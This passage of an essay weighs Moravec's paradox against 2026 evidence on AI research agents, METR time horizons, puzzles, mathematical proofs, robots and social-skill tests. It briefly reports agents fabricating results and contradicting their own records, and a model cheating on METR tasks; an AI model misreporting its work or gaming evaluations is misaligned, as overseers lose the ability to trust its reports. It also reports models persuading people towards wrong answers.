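In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan distinguishes closed domains such as chess, which have complete rules, from open domains such as law or scientific research, where almost any fact about the world may matter. He argues that people who overlook how much harder open domains are for machines see AI win at chess and conclude that it will soon be superhuman at running a company or a government. Narayanan and Erdil therefore disagree directly about management.

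In January 2026, Narayanan described superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. Later that year, models solved a series of open problems in mathematics, so that claim no longer holds for reasoning in general. Narayanan's other suggestion, that AI is limited where nobody can check its answers quickly, has held up much better, since answers are easiest to check in mathematics.

The mathematical results make the line between closed and open domains less useful. The rules of proof are complete, but no rule tells a mathematician which idea to try or which definition to invent. Software is similar, because programs have to work in a messy world but programmers can often test whether they do. How easily someone can check the result therefore seems a better guide than whether the domain has complete rules. By July, Narayanan (2026) accepted in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI was advancing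 very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but still expected its effects on work to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most of the evidence comes from AI research, which includes many tasks of both kinds.

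The most detailed test is by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, a model that works through a long task with software tools. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computers for running experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

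Project managers would recognize the agents' mistakes. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half of their credits unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it. They also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviews found many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that the lack of good feedback harms agents during training rather than during the work itself.

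Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the tests. Other groups have found much the same:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement.
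- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records.
- Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added open-ended tasks to the tests run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. One task was to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful.

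These results fit the feedback explanation, but most of them measure the gap only once, so they do not show that it is growing. Some open-ended skills have clearly improved. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly did not choose better questions. They also mention an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. None of these tests involved an employee or a client, so applying them to managers and social workers is an extrapolation.

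### What each explanation predicts

The table gives forecasts for three tasks from each job. "Early" and "late" refer to order, not to dates. The column on tacit knowledge applies to software that follows written rules. The next column applies to models that learn from examples, and covers whether the right examples exist.

Every explanation, including Erdil's, predicts that machines will draw up staff schedules early, so success there doesn't favour any of them. Reorganizing departments is a better test because Erdil's reasoning suggests that machines will do at least the planning early, while all three explanations in the table suggest late automation. Winning a parent's trust is another good test. This should be very hard for machines if natural selection strongly favoured the ability to read people, but under the feedback explanation they have a reasonable chance of learning at least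 the conversational part.

| Task | Tacit knowledge | Training data | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager:** draw up the staff schedule | Early; the rules about hours and cover are easy to state | Fairly early; schedules are private but simple | Early; a program can spot gaps at once |
| **Manager:** choose between two job candidates | Late; managers cannot fully say what they look for | In between; employers keep applications and ratings, but only for people they hired | Late; results take years and nobody sees how the other candidate would have done |
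| **Manager:** decide which of two departments should absorb the other | Late; the decision depends on a sense of who will cooperate | Late; such decisions are rare and the real arguments often go unrecorded | Late; there is one result, years later, with many other causes |
| **Social worker:** write a case report from notes | Late; nobody can state complete rules for a good summary | Early; similar prose is plentiful, though case files are private | Fairly early; a reader can check facts against the notes, but not so easily what the report should stress |
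| **Social worker:** win the trust of a parent who does not want help | Late; workers cannot fully explain how they do it | Late; the conversations are private and few people record them | In between; the parent reacts at once, but the reaction may mislead |
| **Social worker:** decide whether a child can safely stay at home | Late; much depends on impressions from the visit | Late; the files omit much of what the worker noticed | Very late; harm may stay hidden, and nobody sees the result of the other choice |

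## What people and models find hard in mathematics, perception and movement

The explanations so far assume the pattern is real and give different causes for it. A graph of how hard tasks are for people against how hard they are for machines would test the pattern. Nobody has drawn that graph, but researchers have measured a good part of it for software and smaller parts for puzzles and mathematics.

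### How the choice of tasks can create a paradox

The sample of tasks behind Moravec's paradox is skewed, because AI researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan also explains why they focus on the other tasks. They care about soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because human players prove that the skill is possible. They care about web search, where machines far outdo people, because it makes workers more productive.

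A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Take 100 tasks, 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is exactly zero. Now suppose that people who write about AI mention only a fifth of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, but all of the others. Among the tasks they mention, the correlation is about −0.67.

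| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 of them mentioned | 25 tasks, all mentioned |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all mentioned | 25 tasks, 5 of them mentioned |

When the quadrants balance like this, the correlation is the number of tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, minus the number that are easy for one and hard for the other, divided by the total. For the 60 tasks mentioned, that is (10 − 50)/60, or about −0.67. Most researchers would call that a strong correlation, but here it comes entirely from which tasks writers chose to mention.

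The same filter can make a positive correlation look negative. If 70 of the 100 tasks were either easy for both people and machines or hard for both, the true correlation would be 0.4. If only a fifth of those 70 were mentioned, along with all of the other 30, the correlation among the mentioned tasks would be (14 − 30)/44, or −0.36.

None of this establishes the true correlation. But a list of striking cases is very weak evidence, and for any test we should ask which quadrant its designers left out. The bias can also run the other way. For example, a designer measuring how long people take on each task has to drop every task that people can't do.

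### How long a task takes people

The largest set of measurements comes from METR, which scores the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The organisation introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works now. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. A model gets the same instructions and tools and makes six separate attempts, and a program marks each one as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

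log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when log₂(t) equals α/β, so the model's "50% time horizon" is 2 to the power α/β, in minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

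In METR's data, models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, which is the opposite of what we would see if tasks that are harder for people were easier for machines. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, from 2025, had one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So in software, models have progressed from tasks that people finish quickly to tasks that take people days.

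In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, and compared this with the time people needed. Over the whole range, from seconds to about 30 hours, human time predicted AI difficulty well. Between 2 and 30 minutes it predicted almost nothing, and a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. There could even be a small local paradox in this range, with longer tasks easier for models, because the method does not let the curve slope downward and would have shown such a stretch as flat.

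Whether a given model can do a task also depends a lot on things about the task other than its length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if only a task's length and a model's general ability mattered.

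The longest tasks are the least reliable part of the data. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and experts had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from March, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In June, METR declined to give a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success.

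The overall trend is more robust than any of these numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The finding that matters for the paradox is that success falls as tasks get longer, and none of these problems comes close to reversing it.

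The bigger question is how far the result extends beyond software. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so most are the kind on which one would expect training to work best. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, the time humans needed had little to do with whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian mention a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

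Tests inside AI companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents handle jobs from the company's own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs, but only about a quarter of the complex programming for inference (running a model after its training). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with extrapolations from METR's chart of time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes.

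That comparison depends on a chain of conversions between different measures, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. METR itself would expect some gap, since its agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Judgment was still a weak spot in the November update, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

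### Counting, puzzles and games

Software engineers' tasks are hard for most people, so for the other side of the graph we need tasks that almost anyone can do. Economists already use such tasks to study effort, paying volunteers to do dull exercises, and they now worry that volunteers will have a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these exercises to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model saw an image of the page that a volunteer would see and had 20 attempts at each exercise, and only exact answers counted.

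| Exercise | Average score of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid of 16 that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode seven digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Type out 12 distorted characters | 77.4% |
| Copy nine special characters, including spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones | 27.2% |
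| Complete a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues observe that addition, which economists have traditionally considered demanding, is among the easiest of their eight exercises to delegate to a model, while counting zeros, which takes less thought, is among the hardest. This looks like a small example of Moravec's paradox. Sudoku doesn't quite fit, because models do worst on it and it is surely the most demanding of the eight for people too.

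Scores also varied widely between models. The best were 85% on counting zeros, 85% on Sudoku (by a different model) and 75% on copying characters. The models predate the summer of 2026 and were limited to two minutes and 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning and answer together. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models would probably score higher.

In counting zeros, a small difference in error rate may separate a task that machines "can't do" from one they can. Each table has 150 cells. If a model misreads one cell in a hundred, and any misreading spoils the answer, it gets the whole table right 0.99¹⁵⁰ of the time, or 22%, which is close to the average score. A person with the same error rate would also fail most tables. If the model misreads one cell in a thousand, it gets 86% of tables right, which is close to the best score. This is only a rough estimate, because misreadings can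 cancel out and may not be independent, but it suggests that a tenfold drop in a small error rate is enough to move the exercise from one side of the graph to the other, without any change in the kind of ability.

An earlier study describes the same mechanism. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 and 2025 exercises such as counting words, then lengthened the exercises without making them harder to understand. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. OpenAI's o1 counted words almost perfectly in short paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count at least three different words in texts of 2,000 words or more.

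Malek and colleagues also collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one until the answer was obvious. One original asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour, if any two of different colours that meet both turn into the third. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each one can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon. Models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often repeating the reasoning for the famous puzzle. Every model did better when the team told the easy version with a new story, such as football fans who change teams, so the failure came at least partly from having memorized the original. The edited puzzles are easier for people and harder for models, but because of the content of the internet rather than evolution.

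Newer models have closed much of this gap. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, tested that model on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out any reasoning. The model came close to the maximum score. Some of the largest gains were on puzzles, including the two ARC-AGI sets, which require the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and were once a favourite example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The model's estimated time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

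*Playing With AI* tested chatbots on the 1977 text adventure *Zork* in early 2026. The best chatbot scored about 75 of 350 points, and the average was below 10% of the maximum. Neither a detailed manual nor a setting for longer reasoning helped. ChatGPT kept going back to open a mailbox that it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark its way through a maze and later walked into a dark area without it.

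Those mistakes look silly, and they resemble the ones research agents made when they stuck with a failing plan. But the experiment had no human players, and the author describes the game as challenging, so we don't know which quadrant *Zork* belongs in. The chatbots are also at least a generation old now.

### Mathematics in 2026

At the other extreme are problems that no person had solved. Perhaps the most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the community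 that maintains Lean certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the forum author djbinder, reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

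On METR's scale, these problems would take people decades or centuries, far longer than any task in its set, yet the same generation of models still failed at many jobs that OpenAI's staff finish in an afternoon. The time people need is therefore a poor guide to how hard different kinds of work are for models.

A list of solved problems is again a list of striking cases, so we also need the number of attempts to judge whether the hardest tasks for people are easy for machines. OpenAI supplied something close to that number in October. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, 2026).

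That is about 9%. A mathematician given one sitting per problem would presumably have scored close to zero, so the model was far better than people at this. But OpenAI had no progress to post on about nine problems in ten, and the bold version of the paradox requires such problems to be easy for models, not just easier for models than for people.

These results also complicate one of Narayanan's own examples. In the quadrant of tasks that are hard for both people and AI, Narayanan puts the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete". A fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one. Narayanan writes that there are strong mathematical reasons to think these problems will stay hard for AI forever.

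One such reason was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. The hypothesis stated that in the worst case the number of steps must grow like 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). There is a method for solving 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

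With 10,000 variables, for example, a method would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps if the old exponent were n/10, and 2¹⁰⁰ if the new one were the square root of n. (Both exponents are invented for illustration.) The second number is vastly smaller but still far too large for any computer. P versus NP, the question of whether these problems have truly fast methods, also remains open. Very large cases of NP-complete problems are therefore probably still hard for everyone, but there is now one less reason to think they always will be. Finding the better method was also a task that was hard for everyone, and it has now been done.

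As models improve, tasks that were hard for both people and models become easy for models, and they don't become hard again. Any correlation between what people and models find hard therefore describes only the time when it was measured. If writers had drawn their graph in 2024, the Riemann hypothesis would have counted against the paradox, but now it counts in its favour.

### Robots and self-driving cars

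A fair test of a robot's movement would count its attempts and failures at a task in rooms it had not seen before. The public gets videos instead. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Outsiders can't check, because no general-purpose robot is available to the public the way ChatGPT is. A public competition such as the World Humanoid Robot Games makes it harder to show only the best attempts. The few clips Newman had watched from the games showed some impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

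A video of a successful attempt is weak evidence of a robot's reliability. Even if the company filmed only one attempt and it succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in a row would rule out only rates below about 74%. To show that a robot fails less than once in a hundred tries, the company would need about 300 attempts without a failure. METR and others publish this kind of count for hundreds of software tasks.

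Without such counts, the best evidence is what engineers say robots still lack. A human hand has about two dozen ways to bend and some 17,000 touch sensors. Newman writes that some robot hands can bend in as many ways, up to 27, but none match the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. This part of the problem has little to do with the brain's algorithms, which are central to Erdil's theory, because even a perfect controller would need a durable hand.

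Robots still struggle with tasks closer to what Moravec had in mind, such as picking an object out of a crowded scene, seeing where it is safe to step, and changing plans when a child runs into the kitchen. Wheeled robots avoid some of these problems because they rarely fall over, but they can't climb stairs or step over clutter. Both wheeled and legged robots are very poorly suited to visiting a frightened family in a cluttered third-floor flat.

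Driving is a counterexample to Moravec's paradox. It requires fast perception of a changing scene and constant physical control, and Polanyi used it as an example of know-how that nobody can put into words. Yet driverless cars now carry passengers on public roads, and Narayanan says they are already much safer than human drivers. Progress was slow, as Waymo began its road tests more than fifteen years ago, but driverless cars were carrying passengers while robots were still failing to clear tables.

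Driving is probably easier to automate than tidying a room for engineering reasons. A car has a few controls while a hand has dozens of joints, roads have markings and rules, and when a human driver takes over, it is immediately clear that something went wrong. Evolutionary age alone does not explain the difference, because both tasks rely on equally old kinds of perception. For a child protection worker who spends half the day on the road, a machine may therefore take over the driving well before it can do anything useful at a family's home.

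### Which version of the paradox fits

The strong version of Moravec's paradox, that tasks harder for people are easier for machines, fits the evidence worst. In software, where researchers have scored many tasks by their difficulty for both people and models, tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. In mathematics, the model that tried open problems failed to solve most of them.

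The weaker claim, that difficulty for people has little to do with difficulty for models, mostly holds when we compare different kinds of task. Models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at a few hours of ordinary programming, and no one would have guessed from human effort that driving would be automated before dishwashing. Within one kind of task, the claim is wrong or at least too strong, because longer programs, tables and chains of reasoning are harder for both people and models. The forum reader suggested much the same in saying that the paradox appears only when one compares different kinds of problem.

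Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a forecast. Machines did become good at mathematics before housework. But they learned to recognize objects and drive sooner than the evolutionary age of the skills involved would suggest, and in software they managed short tasks before long ones, which is the opposite of hardest first. Anyone using the paradox to predict which jobs will be automated would have to sort tasks by kind before asking how hard they are. Making a manager's schedule and writing a social worker's report are the kinds of task that models handle well, while a home visit is partly the kind that robots don't. These measurements don't cover the conversations that make up most of both jobs.

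## How models perform on tests of social skill

Social interaction is a single peak on Moravec's map, but psychologists divide it into skills and test many of them separately, because someone may be good at guessing what a colleague thinks and bad at calming that colleague down. Researchers have now given models many of these tests, often alongside people, so we can compare human and machine difficulty for some of the skills that managers and social workers use all day.

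### What other people know and want

The classic test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. For example, a man leaves his keys in a drawer and goes out, his wife moves them to a shelf, and the reader has to say where he will look first. In 2024, Michal Kosinski suggested, based on 40 such tasks, that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in models. Tomer Ullman and others objected that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. Malek and colleagues later found much the same with edited puzzles.

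The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may measure one thing in people and another in models. The survey also covers ExploreToM, a method of searching for new and deliberately difficult stories that test reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, two models from 2024, did only slightly better than chance on these stories.

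Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to cover theory of mind more broadly in *CogToM*. They turned 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, each about a short written scene. They tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The oldest got about half of the questions right, and the best, including GPT-5.1, got more than 80% right.

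For each task, Tong and colleagues also compared the models' average accuracy with how often two trained annotators had independently chosen the same answer. The two figures were close on most tasks, so models made more mistakes where the annotators disagreed more. But on one group of tasks, the annotators agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged only 30% to 80%. The models scored lowest, at under 30%, on tasks about what another person can see. Tong and colleagues call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

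These tasks still test perception through written descriptions. For example, the model reads a description of some objects and has to work out how they look from someone else's position. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, yet the median score was about 20%. The models must have favored some of the wrong answers, perhaps because those answers described the scene from the wrong person's position. The team also asked a model to write more questions of this kind, and it could not produce any with the right structure.

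Children learn early that someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it, and only later that people can hide their feelings. GPT-5.1 did worse on the early skill, scoring 62% on questions about seeing and knowing and 96% on questions about hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older model, scored 5% on the earliest skill in the sequence, understanding that other people may like different things, and 71% on hidden emotions.

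The plot is weaker evidence for the paradox than these scores. It averages over models dating back to 2023, all of which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. It also treats agreement between experts as a measure of how easy a task is, although two experts can agree on the answer to a hard question. Models already do very well on the usual tasks, and most of the tasks in the unusual group are ones that Tong and colleagues added. A team that looks for weaknesses will find some, so we can't tell from the size of the group how common such tasks are.

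GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the questions it later answered, which may have raised its scores, although human annotators checked the questions. That possible advantage makes its 62% on seeing and knowing even more surprising.

### Knowing the right thing to do

Tests of emotional intelligence are closer to a manager's daily work. In one question, a colleague you like tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from cancelling the meeting and having coffee with him to telling him the meeting is too important to miss.

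Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, ten times each, around the end of 2024. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. On the test with the tearful colleague, the models scored 75% and people 45%. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, reached a similar conclusion for questions about how to act in social situations.

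The comparison favors the models in two ways. The people were mostly students, university staff and paid online workers, not managers or social workers. And in the two workplace tests, people chose what they would most likely think or do, while the scoring followed psychological theory. Someone may know that a good colleague would cancel a meeting but answer that they would go. The models led by 30 points on both of these tests and by 18 to 26 on the other three. Part of their lead may therefore come from people admitting they would not do what they knew was best, rather than from not knowing it.

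Models may also have seen the questions during training. The full question lists for three of the tests are online, but copyright protects the items of one workplace test, and the models' lead was no smaller there. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. When they compared every new scenario with every old one, 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were as difficult as the old ones on average, but individual tests differed. People got 93% on ChatGPT's version of one test and 69% on the original, while on another they got 47% on ChatGPT's version and 68% on the original. A model that had only memorized the old questions could hardly have written these new tests.

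These tests also provide a small part of the missing comparison between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. Across all 105 questions, the share of people who answered correctly and the share of models' answers that were correct had a correlation of 0.46. Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, which is the opposite of what the strong version of the paradox predicts.

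### Comforting and persuading

Schlegel and colleagues mention a study in which ChatGPT answered patients' questions from an online forum, and health professionals rated its replies as better and more empathic than those of physicians. The patients who had asked the questions did not rate the replies, so we don't know whether they would have felt cared for, or would still have felt that way after learning that a machine wrote the replies.

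*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as people on controversial topics, even though participants knew they were talking to a machine. The result may not apply to comforting people. An argument can be good whoever makes it, but part of the comfort of being listened to may come from believing that a person is listening.

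Liu and colleagues had 888 people answer ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards one answer, which was right about half the time. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. People gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger when the partner pushed the wrong answer (46% for Claude against 35% for people) than when it pushed the right one (89% against 85%).

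*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found no overall difference in how persuasive models and people were, with an estimated effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied a lot, mostly with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, so the average is not much use for predicting how persuasive a current model will be.

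The best evidence on newer models is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. Some chose their own topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

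The AI's advantage came mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers restricted it to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. Supplying information quickly would help a manager who has to explain a new pension scheme to 300 people. It would probably help a social worker less with a parent who refuses to open the door, since the parent doesn't lack information. All of these conversations took place in writing, so nobody could see facial expressions.

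Negotiation differs from persuasion because the other side, such as a union representative or a landlord, wants something in return, can make a counteroffer and can walk away. The NegotiationToM test measures whether a model can follow what both sides in a negotiation want and intend, but a model could pass it and still make bad deals.

### Watching people

A social worker on a home visit has to notice where people are looking, but software that counsels clients or interviews job applicants by text does not. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 1,208 clips of young children and the adults around them, each about twelve seconds long. People and 17 models watched the clips without sound and answered multiple-choice questions about them. People got 87.5% right overall, and the best model got 76%.

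The table gives the percentage scores for each kind of question. The last column gives the best model's score on each kind, so it somewhat overstates how well any one model did overall.

| Question about the clip | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | 90.6 | 94.9 |
| How old is the child? | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| What is the main activity? | 67.8 | 83.4 |
| What is someone paying attention to? | 88.7 | 91.7 |
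| Are they attending to the same thing? | 93.2 | 62.0 |
| What happens at a given moment? | 95.3 | 67.3 |
| Did the other person react? | 79.3 | 75.6 |
| What caused the reaction? | 86.1 | 76.7 |
| What did the action lead to? | 94.0 | 59.6 |

The models did worst on the three questions that people did best on. This is about as clear a case of Moravec's paradox as one could expect from a single test. Across all nine questions, though, the correlation between people's scores and the models' scores is only about −0.35, which is weak for so few questions, because both did well on where the clip was filmed and how old the child was.

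Some of the gap may come from the size of the models. The OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were both small versions, and larger ones would probably do better. Some of it may also come from models seeing only a limited number of video frames, so that a glance may fall between two of them. Typical accuracy on what happened at a given moment rose from about 44% for actions shorter than a second to about 60% for those lasting five seconds or more.

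Huynh and colleagues also tested two models on real work from a coaching programme for parents. In the programme, an editor picks out moments when a parent responds well to something a child does, and describes them so that the coach can show them to the parent. The models received the clip and a description of either the child's action or the parent's response, and had to describe the other. Without sound, the larger model recovered about 16% of what the editors had noted about the child's action and 12% of what they had noted about the adult's response. Child protection workers need the same skill when they check whether a parent notices that a baby wants something.

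Models have similar trouble with groups of adults. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on who is talking to whom, partly using video from a camera worn by one of the people. Gemini 4 Argon, from Google's newest family of models, got 66% on the main tasks but only 47% on those about how the conversation changed. When a speaker turned from the wearer to somebody else, it recognized the change 14% of the time. In 101 of 150 cases where the wearer was not part of an exchange, it answered that the wearer was. An assistant with this weakness would be a poor guide to a tense staff meeting, where it matters who is addressing whom.

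### When people are not very good either

People are not always better than models at these tests, and some social judgments that feel easy are mostly guesswork. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell from 20-second clips of two people chatting whether the pair already knew each other. Every pair was playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic gave no clue. About 90 people judged the clips in each of three forms, and 26 models judged one or more forms.

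| Form of the clip | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound only | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, and one person watching the video did only slightly better. With only 96 clips, the best model and the majority vote do not differ reliably in any row. People improved when they could see the pair as well as hear them, but the best model did not. Unlike the people, it answered "strangers" most of the time. In the video clips it recognized 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other.

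Managers and social workers usually have to judge alone, so the average person is the more relevant comparison, and the best model outperformed the average person in every row. This result should be discounted somewhat, because picking the best of several models favours the models, and most of the others scored close to chance.

These results fit poorly with Erdil's use of performance variance. People differed very little in this skill. Girard and colleagues estimate that someone one standard deviation better than the average judge would be right only about three percentage points more often, and people's scores on a social intelligence questionnaire did not predict their accuracy from sound or video. On Erdil's theory, such a small gap suggests an old, well-developed skill that machines will copy late, but the best models already match the average person. A small gap can also mean that the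 task gives everyone little information to judge from.

Tests of reading moods are less certain still. For *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters with degrees in behavioural or social science to mark signs of hesitation, stress, scepticism and seven other states in recorded conversations. The raters often disagreed, with agreement of 0.25 on stress and 0.19 on interest, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team, most of whom work for the company Interhuman AI, combined at least three raters' judgments into a reference answer and scored everyone against it on a scale up to 100.

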